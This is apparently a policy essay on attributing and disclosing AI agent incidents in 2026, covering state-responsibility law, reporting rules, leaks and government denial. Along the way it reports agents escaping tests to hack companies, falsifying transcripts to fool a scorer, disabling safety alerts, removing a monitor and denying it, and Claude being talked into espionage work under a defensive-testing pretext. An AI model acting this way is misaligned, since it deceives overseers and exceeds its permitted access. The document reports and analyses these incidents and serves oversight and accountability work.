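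The evidence about the model is strong. Anthropic runs Claude, so it could see the requests sent to Claude and the accounts they came from. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude sent several requests a second for sustained periods, which is faster than a person could type commands.

The report says much less about the operator. It describes a well-resourced, professionally coordinated group that told Claude it was doing defensive testing for legitimate security firms. The attackers mostly used open-source hacking tools, which are poor evidence of identity because many people have them. The choice of targets fits espionage, but many governments spy on technology companies and each other.

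Anthropic's report links the attackers to China, and a shorter announcement with the same title says the company made this assessment "with high confidence". Neither document explains the assessment, names a victim or publishes network addresses that others could look for in their own logs. Anthropic may have had good evidence, such as payment details or information from other companies, and publishing it could have taught the attackers how to avoid detection. But without that evidence, outside readers can't judge whether the high confidence is justified.

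The notified victims and the authorities Anthropic worked with could compare its account with their own records. Everyone else could check little more than whether the account was consistent. Anthropic's announcement originally stated that Claude made "thousands of requests per second". The day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake doesn't undermine the main finding, but outsiders had no logs to check either figure against.

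On 14 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). This denial was easy to make because Anthropic had published no evidence of the state link for China to explain. After the ruthenium leak, by contrast, Russian officials had to offer some other explanation for measurements from 29 countries.

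### When a laboratory's act is the state's

An investigator who has identified the operator still has to connect it to a government. The main legal rules are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Courts and governments widely regard many of the Articles as customary law, though the Articles are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

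| Who ran the agents? | Does the conduct count as the state's? |
|---|---|
| A government laboratory | Yes, under Article 4; under Article 7, even if its staff exceeded their authority or disobeyed orders |
| A company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | Yes, when it acts in that capacity (Article 5) |
| A private laboratory acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Yes, for that particular conduct (Article 8) |
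| A private laboratory that the state only funds, licenses or buys from | Generally no |
| A private laboratory whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | Yes, to the extent that the state adopts it (Article 11) |

International law sets a high bar for holding a state responsible for a private group's acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It held that this support did not make the US legally responsible for the rebels' violations of the laws of war, because responsibility would have required effective control of the operations in which the violations happened. By the same reasoning, a state whose defence ministry pays for most of a company's research is not automatically responsible for a break-in by the company's agents.

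These rules fit runaway agents poorly because nobody ordered what the agents did. If a private laboratory lost control of them, Article 8 would be hard to apply unless the state had directed the operation that went wrong. The case is easier if a national laboratory ran the agents, since running them was itself the state's conduct. The government could still argue that the break-in was an accident and breached no obligation. The Articles do not themselves require intent, but a particular obligation may.

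A state can also be responsible for failing to act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the same court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. If officials in the invented case learned on the second day that agents were inside a foreign company and did nothing for the remaining three days, they would be in a weaker position than if they had found out a month later. The date when the government found out therefore matters even if an investigator cannot prove that it directed the laboratory.

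These rules let a government admit the event without accepting responsibility. It could, for example, confirm that agents entered the foreign company but say that the laboratory was an independent contractor or that a criminal had stolen the laboratory's account. To answer such claims, an investigator would need to know who owned the laboratory, who set its tasks and who could order it to shut the agents down.

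A government may also admit an act without admitting legal liability, and such an admission would be enough for an investigator trying to establish the facts. The US Navy shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people. The US government acknowledged that its ship had fired and expressed regret. In a 1996 settlement, it agreed to compensate the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

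### Would agent identifiers help?

Some researchers want AI agents to carry identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers them alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could show a website which model it is dealing with, who operates that model and whom to contact if something goes wrong.

A written label is easy to forge, so a more secure version uses a digital signature. The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and any website can check the signature with the public key. Unlike the name "OpenAIResearcher" on a wiki, a valid signature would be very hard to fake without the secret key. Signatures would largely solve the problem of planted evidence, though someone who stole the key could still frame its owner.

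Signatures work well for operators who want to be recognised. OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT's web-browsing agent in 2025, which lets websites distinguish the agent from impostors. But an operator that wants to hide can leave its agents' requests unsigned. Websites could not treat every unsigned request as suspicious, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either.

Identifiers can fail even when the operator is honest. If the agent's own software adds the signature, a misbehaving agent may be able to remove it. The developer could instead sign all traffic as it leaves its network, but an agent that found another way out would avoid this. Requests sent through a web archive, as in the Canadian case, would reach the target unsigned unless the archive passed the signature on.

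Governments could make cloud companies verify their customers' identities and record which ones run agents. Investigators with legal access to those records could then trace an IP address to a specific customer, where now it leads only to the cloud company. This could help identify private developers that rent computers from cloud companies. It would do little to identify someone running an open-weight model on their own machine, or a national laboratory with its own data centre.

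Widespread identifiers might still help an investigator narrow the list of suspects. If four of the five laboratories signed everything their agents sent, unsigned traffic would seem to come from the fifth, though it might also come from agents that had escaped from one of the other four. The investigator would therefore need to know how reliably each laboratory's signing kept working after an agent escaped.

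## Getting the evidence out through insiders, the press and compulsory reports

The records that could settle a disputed attribution often exist, but the people who hold them have reasons to keep them private. Outsiders see them if a holder publishes them, an insider leaks them, or a law requires their disclosure. In 2026, each of these routes worked to some extent for records held by companies.

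### What publication would cost each holder

Developers have the fullest records of AI incidents and the most to lose from disclosing them. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had "lost control" of its agents over 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had made public or outsiders had found, and well over twice the roughly 30 cases that four companies together disclosed between July and October. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and no court has tested the state's claims. But if the figure is right, the public did not know about most of OpenAI's losses of control as of October.

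The lawsuit also gives developers a reason to disclose less in future, because it draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. The state would have had much less evidence to use against a company that had published nothing.

A cloud company that published a customer's rental records could break a contract and frighten other customers. The suspected customer might also be one of its largest.

Companies that disclose a breach risk embarrassment and lawsuits over poor security. Hugging Face had a practical reason to speak, since it needed its users to change their passwords, but a company without such a reason might repair the damage and say nothing. Privacy laws in many countries require companies to warn people whose personal data has been stolen. These warnings can help investigators, although they don't have to mention AI.

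Outside reviewers see a developer's records only if the developer lets them. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR want to stay on good terms with OpenAI so they can continue their work. OpenAI set dates for the Hugging Face review that left out a separate compromise of its own systems, which continued afterwards.

### An intelligence service with proof

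An intelligence service may have the best evidence against a foreign government, but using it could mean losing the source. After Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines 007 in 1983, the United States played a recording of the Soviet pilot at the UN Security Council. A Japanese listening post had made the recording, so Japan also had to accept that playing it showed Moscow which Soviet radio channels others could hear.

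An intelligence service would probably lose more by revealing what it had learned from inside an AI laboratory's network. That access could let it follow a rival's progress in AI for years, and it would be giving that up to expose one runaway incident that might already be over. It would have more reason to disclose the incident if the agents were still loose, because silence could then put its own country at risk.

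The service has options short of publishing the recording or intercept. It could warn the victim privately, so that the victim searches its own logs and finds the intruder. It could publish its conclusion without the evidence, which would protect the source but leave outsiders with little to check. Or it could point a journalist to a trace that is already public, such as an obscure wiki, which anyone could check without knowing where the tip came from. The journalist should still ask what the service left out, since a rival government has an obvious interest in the story.

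### Leaks to the press

In September 2026 Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The public learned of this from the newspaper, about four months after it happened. Irregular had been running the tests, so people at more than one company could have known about the break-ins.

The DseWiki story also depended on insiders. According to Nolan, the OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. In its complaint, California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI denies that its lawyers pressured anyone over the wiki.

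Both companies confirmed the main facts once a newspaper had them. A leak can work even without documents, because a company that falsely denies the story has to worry about regulators, shareholders and its other staff. A government can more easily refuse to comment, so somebody leaking from a state laboratory would need evidence that outsiders could test, such as part of a log that matches the victim's records.

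A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose 50 people know about an incident and each has a 2% chance of leaking it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 64%. If only ten people know, it is 18%. A government can make a leak much less likely by frightening its staff. If the threat of prison cuts each person's chance of leaking to 0.2%, the chance of a leak from the group of 50 falls to about 10%. These figures are invented, and colleagues who talk to each other may not decide independently.

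### Company employees and state employees

California's SB 53 protects AI company employees who work on critical safety risks. Developers may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

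These protections do not extend to talking to a reporter. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists "media leaks" of confidential information as misconduct, along with taking internal information out of the company. Such rules are common in business, but under them an employee could be dismissed for copying agent logs for a newspaper, yet may be protected for describing the same logs to the attorney general. The EU's whistleblower directive is a little more generous, protecting people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of its own rules.

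The directive does not cover classified information. In the United States, intelligence employees can complain to an inspector general or, by a set procedure, to the intelligence committees of Congress, whose members are normally bound to secrecy too. Telling a journalist can be a crime. In 2018 a US court sentenced Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, to five years and three months in prison for sending a news site one classified report on Russian hacking. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave the Sunday Times photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1986, served 18 years in prison.

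An engineer at the invented laboratory would face this second kind of law. Security checks might also catch someone who copied files, so outsiders may be more likely to hear a spoken account than to see a log.

### What developers have to report

Two sets of rules were in force in December 2026, one in the European Union and one in California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

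| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Is the report published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to property or, in the code, a serious cybersecurity breach | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": one of three kinds of harm, or dangerous deception of the developer by its model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, an authority such as the police | No; anonymised annual summaries begin in 2027 |
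| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Not routinely; the office is to publish annual reports |

Nolan places the European deadlines in Article 55 of the Act, but they come from the code, which developers choose whether to sign. OpenAI has signed it. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's looser wording. Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The breach category includes the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving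 the incident. The final report must cover the chain of events, the people affected and the root cause.

The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. No deadline therefore applies while a break-in goes unnoticed, as the one at the Medicare portal did for most of the summer.

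The public can remain uninformed even when a developer reports an incident. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. OpenAI may have filed it before the news broke or in response to it. According to Nolan, OpenAI had also refused to tell two members of the US Congress whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face attack. An investigator should ask every regulator that might have a report, since one may confirm something that another has never been told.

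Investigators could themselves report critical safety incidents under California's SB 53, which requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from members of the public as well as developers. The office would not have to publish what it received, but it would have a reason to question the developer. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation are small for companies of this size. The EU can fine the developer of a large general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

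### Why the Hugging Face attack might not have counted

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, yet US state law may not have required OpenAI to tell anyone. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require at least an actual bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

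Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met all three. When they wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available to finish the task. The second condition was easier to meet, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability and nobody had planned an attack on a real company. The third looked hardest to meet, because these laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack's limited damage was far below that threshold.

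The case for deception got stronger in August, when the outside reviewers found that some agents had falsified their transcripts to fool an automated scorer. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that a scorer marks tests and is not a control. The condition about catastrophic risk would still be in doubt. California warns in its complaint of cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, but The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* describes the state's legal claims as public nuisance and unfair competition. The state may have chosen these claims for tactical reasons, though the choice fits the view that the reporting law was a poor match.

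The developer is also the first to decide whether an incident must be reported. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company investigates each incident and then analyses whether any law requires a report. If it decides that none does, the state may never learn that a report was considered. Arnold and Llerena point out that the reporting requirement is circular, because the law requires a report only if an event was deceptive or dangerous, but officials often need a report to find that out.

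They would make developers report stolen models and losses of control even when no harm resulted, with a brief notice first and the details later. One danger is that a company required to report whatever it finds has a reason not to look. They suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, and would let companies submit anonymous or combined reports. Anonymous reports would help officials see trends but would not help anyone trace a particular event.

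### When officials demand the records

A government can subpoena material that no reporting law covers. California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, in which the state says it got public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" describing selected incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

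Even this limited reply gave a figure of over 80 losses of control, far more than any outside search had found. The Next Web reports that 15 states had also demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence. Such a demand takes little effort and makes it legally dangerous to delete logs, so an investigator may achieve more by persuading a prosecutor to send one early than by publishing an incomplete accusation.

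### State laboratories and the exemptions

None of these duties would help much with the hypothetical laboratory. The EU's AI Act exempts national security systems, and its rules for large models generally apply only once a model is on the European market. California's law exempts lawful federal activity, and US states generally cannot regulate federal operations.

The exemptions have limits. If the laboratory also sold its model to European businesses, the AI Act could apply to the civilian product. A private contractor that trained the model might also have its own duties. An investigator should check the contracts and any commercial release before assuming that the law imposes no duties.

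Compulsory reports can also go to the same government that is hiding the incident. The Future of Life Institute describes Chinese rules that require providers of generative AI to report unlawful content and misuse by users to the authorities. These rules are mainly about content, but even a broad duty of this kind would inform only the government, so a company that obeyed it would be helping any officials who wanted to keep an incident secret.

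### OpenAI's voluntary reports

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, and it added another report on 20 October. NDTV describes two cases from coding work inside the company. On 3 October an agent switched off safety alerts meant for the security team, and three days later another removed its own monitor and then denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company was still assessing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring more widely.

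The next report, on 18 November, concerned an event a few weeks earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of training meant to protect its models from manipulation, but said it was not sure.

Outsiders almost certainly could not have found the information in these reports. As far as is known, neither the October cases nor the unused scripts affected anyone outside OpenAI, so no victim had logs of them. The October report also came within 17 days of the first event, much faster than the company's disclosure of the wiki. The behaviour was embarrassing enough that the reports cannot be dismissed as advertising.

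These reports are much less useful for judging how many incidents there were. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders have no complete list to compare them with. It also can't report events it didn't notice. OpenAI said it had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, so it may have missed some of the behaviour that most needed reporting. The reports also don't show how OpenAI would handle an incident that exposed it to a large lawsuit. The best test would be for an independent auditor to draw cases at random from the company's internal list and check how many OpenAI had published.

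### Warnings between governments

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The government must then notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected. It must give the nature, time and exact location of the accident "forthwith", then send further details, such as the likely cause and the weather. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although states may report them voluntarily.

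The convention relies on the responsible state to decide whether its accident must be reported. Russia reported nothing about the ruthenium cloud, and it could argue that the levels were too low to require a report. But the duty is at least written down, so other governments can say exactly what a state that failed to report should have done.

On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with regular talks that it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. If it produced a definition of a reportable incident or a deadline for reporting one, neither government seems to have published it. For now the channel appears to let the two governments report incidents to each other without requiring them to.

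It also connects only two countries. If the invented laboratory were American or Chinese and the foreign company were Brazilian, the channel would not help Brazil. A warning between the two powers could limit the damage from runaway agents, which may be worth more than publicity. But both governments might then know about an incident and not want to announce it.

Public health may offer a better model for some AI incidents. Gomez and colleagues point to the World Health Organization's rules, which require a state to report even a single case of smallpox. Governments could agree on a similar short list for AI, including stolen model weights and loss of control, so that reporting wouldn't have to wait for proof of harm. Compliance would still be a problem, because a copied file is much easier to hide than a case of smallpox.

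### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents mostly repeat what the press has already found. The OECD's monitor bases its AI-written summaries on news articles. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), for example, justifies its classification by what "the article explicitly mentions". The same entry says that agents breached Hugging Face and that no agents left OpenAI's network. Both could be true if the agents attacked from OpenAI's own computers, but a reader would struggle to work that out.

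Two OECD entries give the wrong year for the German wiki episode, which took place between May and July 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* puts it in spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* says it started in May 2023. Somebody using these entries to count incidents by year would count the episode twice, each time in the wrong year, and somebody trying to match the agents' activity with a training run or a power record would look at the wrong years.

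The databases are still useful for finding articles, including local reports in other languages. An investigator should take the date from the original record, which for the wiki is its edit history. An empty search result is weak evidence that nothing happened, since an incident that never reached the press is unlikely to have an entry.

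## Judging whether a government would have to admit it

A government can leave published evidence of its own AI incident unanswered if few people understand the evidence, or if admitting the incident would harm the government more than the accusation does. An investigator can choose to publish evidence that more people will understand, but whether an admission would do more harm depends on the government's own interests, which researchers who study state secrecy have tried to explain.

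### Tapes, readings and logs

In September 1983, the United States played a recording at the UN of the Soviet pilot who shot down Korean Air Lines 007 with 269 people on board. He reported that he had fired and that the target was destroyed. Listeners needed a translation to understand him, but no expertise. The Soviet government had first said that the plane flew on towards the Sea of Japan, but on the day of the UN session it admitted that its forces had stopped the flight.

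Even this evidence was flawed, because the American transcript left out that the pilot had also fired bursts from his cannon. The US government corrected it five days later. An investigator with less standing might not be believed after such a mistake.

A radiation reading is less vivid than a voice, because most people don't know what a normal value is. The Chernobyl readings became vivid when they led to the evacuation of a Swedish power station. But anyone with the right instrument could take their own reading, so it was hard to claim the numbers were made up.

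Logs are neither vivid nor easy to check. The record of the intruders at Hugging Face lists about 17,600 actions, and an expert has to explain what the commands did. A government can then find another expert who explains them differently. Nobody can repeat the measurement, because the event is over and the log is its only trace.

An AI incident can still be vivid if people can see the harm. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people who had not consented, some of them children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) describes how governments responded within days. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation, and the European Commission ordered xAI's sister company X to keep its internal documents. xAI then blocked such images only where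 they were illegal. The case passed all three tests, because the images were public, everyone knew which system had made them, and the harm needed no explanation. But because xAI is a private company, the governments had little reason to protect it.

### Dismissing a true report as fake

A government can also claim that the evidence is fake. The benefit of falsely dismissing a true story is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

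Each participant saw a true story about one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician either said nothing or called the story misinformation. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. The researchers wrote the replies themselves and told participants so afterwards.

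In all, 11,820 people read about the remarks and 3,467 watched them on video. Two experiments used both formats, with a transcript of the video as the text. Among the readers in those two experiments, a false dismissal raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), a small to medium effect by the standards of political psychology. In the first experiment, the share of readers who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the other party became more favourable.

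Video was much harder to dismiss. Three of the four comparisons showed no significant gain for the politician. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

In the remaining experiment, with 2,996 people, politicians who falsely claimed misinformation got 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised. A plain denial did not do significantly better than an apology. These results suggest that governments may not see honesty as the safer choice, although in another experiment by the same researchers, fact-checking could eliminate the support gained by lying.

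A politician's rude remark is very different from a runaway AI system, and a survey answer given minutes after reading one story may not last. The wording could also explain part of the gap between text and video. Calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody went to the trouble of making it, which is a bolder claim than saying a written story is untrue. Schiff and colleagues also mention a long-running debate over whether vivid material is more persuasive at all, so the vividness test is open to doubt.

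The findings on belief may matter more for governments. Most of the experiments found no clear effect of a dismissal on whether people believed the scandal. Only the last, which used a more precise question, found that a dismissal reduced the share of people who believed it, from 44% to about 35%. Some people may therefore have supported the politician without accepting the denial.

### Agents' own words and faked video

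Journalists and researchers widely quoted the messages of OpenAI's agents in 2026. The messages are more interesting than most computer records and easier to understand than a list of web requests. A reader with no technical knowledge can understand that the agents called themselves a "swarm" and made backup copies because a moderator kept deleting their pages.

But the agents' messages are still text, which the experiments suggest is the easiest evidence for officials to dismiss. OpenAI quickly confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, so nobody found out whether the public would have believed the messages over a firm denial. If a government denied everything, an investigator would do better to publish the messages with a matching record that somebody else holds.

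Video may also be losing its advantage. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, describes a theory from the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron that as people learn how realistic fakes have become, they find it easier to believe that a real recording is fake. The experiments offer a little support. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, and the only successful dismissal of a video came in the later experiment. But that experiment took place just after US elections, when party loyalties were strong, and it recruited people through a different survey company.

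Since then, tools for making convincing video have become cheap and common. Video is probably easier to dismiss in 2026 than it was in 2021, but these experiments can't show by how much. One clip from an unknown source would be a poor basis for an accusation. Several clips that strangers filmed from different places are harder to explain away, as Iran found after it shot down Ukraine International Airlines 752. But bystanders might have nothing to film if an incident happened inside a computer network.

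### Rivals who keep each other's secrets

A rival government may not help an investigator expose a secret, even if exposure would embarrass the other side. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and the US government found out but kept the secret. The public learned of it from intelligence documents declassified about half a century later, according to Lawfare's review of *Secret Wars*, a book by the political scientist Austin Carson.

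Carson's *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) argues that rivals keep such secrets to limit a war. If Washington had announced that it was fighting Soviet pilots, it would have faced pressure to confront Moscow directly. By staying quiet, it also signalled that it did not want a wider war. In an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson*, he says both sides cared enough about avoiding unwanted escalation to cooperate tacitly in hiding events. He does not claim that this explains all wartime secrecy.

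The same logic could apply to the invented laboratory. Suppose the foreign company is based in a rival nuclear power, whose intelligence service traces the agents to the laboratory. The break-in would look like an attack to the public, and politicians might demand retaliation for an accident, so both governments could prefer to say nothing. An investigator therefore should not assume that a rival would have spoken up if it knew.

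Governments may also hide a violation to stop others from copying it. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* describes two ways publicity can weaken an international rule. If states learn that many others are breaking it, they expect less disgrace for breaking it themselves. And if the violation threatens them directly, as a neighbour's nuclear weapons would, they may break the rule in self-defence.

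Carnegie and Carson's model has three states. The first decides whether to break a rule. The second enforces the rule, sees what the first state does, and chooses whether to reveal a violation. The third learns of a violation only if the enforcer reveals it, and then decides whether to break the rule too. The enforcer should publicise a violation if it can force the first state to back down, but keep quiet if it cannot and the news would tempt others to break the rule. Carnegie and Carson find this pattern in declassified US documents on other countries' nuclear programmes. They also warn that too much concealment can destroy confidence that anyone is enforcing the rule.

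The first mechanism matters less for AI at present because states have few binding rules on AI to protect. The second can operate without a treaty. If a government learned that a rival's AI agents were breaking into companies on their own, it might hurry to build its own agents, and a third country that wanted to prevent this could hide what it knew.

A government that wants to disclose what it knows may still hold back to protect its intelligence sources. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that an international organisation can help if it is equipped to analyse secret material and act on it. Carnegie and Carson apply the argument to nuclear agencies in a later book chapter, *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020). A similar agency for AI could demand answers from the laboratory's government without revealing to the public how it knew what to ask. The US–China incident channel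 seems to have no independent staff to do this.

### Denials that nobody believes

A government may refuse to admit something even when the evidence has convinced everyone. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, distinguish between an operation that is apparent, meaning that others can see who is behind it, and one that the government has acknowledged. They argue that many famous covert operations were apparent all along. For example, Egypt's President Nasser sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s.

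In 1964 a British government committee distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. An operation was untraceable if nobody would suspect Britain or, at worst, nobody could prove its role. It was deniable if there might be evidence of official involvement but ministers still considered a denial in Parliament or at the UN politically feasible.

An unconvincing denial can still be useful because it lets the other side avoid a response it doesn't want to make. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria, and Cormac and Aldrich say the lack of official acknowledgment helped defuse a possible crisis. A refusal to confirm or deny also protects ministers from questions about who approved what. A government can also tell the public its version of events without admitting anything. For example, unnamed US officials gave reporters a favourable account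 of the CIA's drone strikes in Yemen while the programme remained officially secret.

Most of these were deliberate operations, and some made the government look strong. President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82% after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Losing control of AI agents would make a government look incompetent, so it might prefer other countries to suspect a skilful, deliberate hack. That would be dangerous, since the victim's government might retaliate.

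In *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski argue that a state is most likely to claim a cyberattack if it wants the victim to change its behaviour, because the claim makes its next threat more credible. A state that is spying gains nothing from a claim and may lose access to the network. An accident comes with no demand, so on this theory a government has no reason to claim one.

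They also distinguish public acknowledgment from private acknowledgment, in which the attacker quietly tells the victim who it is. The victim can then deal with the problem without public pressure to retaliate. When a victim says it doesn't know the culprit, outsiders cannot tell whether that is true. If the invented laboratory's government had called the foreign company on the third day, the company's public statement might have looked exactly like Hugging Face's first one.

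Hackers and terrorists are keener on publicity. Poznansky and Perkoski note that several terrorist groups may claim responsibility for the same attack, because each wants the reputation it would bring. A hacker group could claim the break-in at the laboratory, and the government would only have to let the claim stand.

### When admission pays

A simple rule helps to sort out these motives. Let A be what the government loses by admitting the incident, p the probability that people disbelieve a denial, L what the government loses if they do, and H the value of any help that only an admission would bring. Admitting leads to a net loss of A − H, and denying leads to an average loss of pL. The government therefore does better to admit the incident when pL + H is greater than A.

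As an invented example, suppose A is 10 and L is 12. If the evidence is strong enough to make p 0.95, and H is 3, then pL + H is 14.4, which is more than A, so the government should admit the incident. If p is only 0.4 and the government needs no help, the total is 4.8, which is less than A, so it should stay silent. If it needs no help, p must exceed about 0.83 for admission to be the better choice.

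Evidence that is public, attributable and vivid mainly raises p. Vivid evidence may also raise L, because people are angrier about a lie they can see through. But if L is smaller than A and the government needs no help, admission will still be the worse option for it, even if nobody believes the denial. With L at 8, for example, the total can never exceed 8. Cormac and Aldrich's open secrets fit this pattern, as does the ruthenium cloud. In such a case, an investigator might achieve more by persuading a parliament or a trading partner to penalise the denial than by collecting more evidence.

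The order of events matters too. Suppose H stays at 3 while new evidence raises p from 0.4 to 0.95. The total rises from 7.8 to 14.4, so a government that was right to stay silent at first should now admit the incident. But if it has firmly denied the incident in the meantime, it would also have to admit to lying. If that raised A from 10 to 15, admission would again be the worse option. This is a reason to question a government before it commits itself, and to ask about specific facts it might confirm without conceding everything.

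The rule is too simple. It treats a government as one person, when the minister who would lose office by admitting the incident may gain nothing from foreign help. Different audiences can also stop believing a denial at different times, with different consequences. Officials may not know what happened, just as OpenAI's senior staff did not know in early July. A government can also admit only part of an event, as Moscow did in its four-sentence statement on Chernobyl. Or it can wait and see, because an admission is harder to reverse than a denial.

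Some scholars doubt that such calculations explain much. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, argues that covert action depends on the stories about threats that matter to the groups keeping a government in power. On this view, a government that had told voters its AI programme protected them from a reckless rival might refuse to admit a loss of control even when admitting it would be in the government's interest.

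### Responses short of admission

Between a full confession and a flat denial, a government has several other options. Some could be partly true.

| Response | What makes it attractive | What could undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, or refusing to confirm or deny | It commits the government to nothing | New evidence over several weeks, or a victim that demands an answer |
| Calling the evidence fake | It works fairly well against text | Matching records from separate organisations |
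| Blaming a company | A contractor may really have run the agents | Contracts that show who set the tasks and who could stop them |
| Calling it a foreign attack | Criminals often use stolen accounts and hijacked machines | Signs that the agents stopped when the laboratory shut something down |
| Calling it a test | Many of the 2026 escapes did begin in tests | A victim that says it never agreed to take part |
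| Settling privately with the victim | It may silence the best witness | Other victims, or a legal duty to tell customers or investors |

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so an investigator who is told that another break-in did too should ask who approved the targets, and whether they did so before or after the break-in.

A private settlement would probably be the hardest response to detect. The company would get money and technical help and avoid publicity about its weak security. But the company may have duties to other people that conflict with staying silent. Companies listed on US stock markets, for example, must normally disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The US attorney general can allow a delay for national security, but the rule would still make it harder for a foreign government to buy an American company's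 silence. These filings are public and need not name an attacker, so they are worth searching for unexplained break-ins during the five days.

### What the 2026 admissions leave open

The company admissions of 2026 are weak evidence of what a state would do. OpenAI faced leaks and subpoenas, and a state laboratory is better protected from both. OpenAI also has customers who might leave if they caught it lying, while a national laboratory's only customer may be the government.

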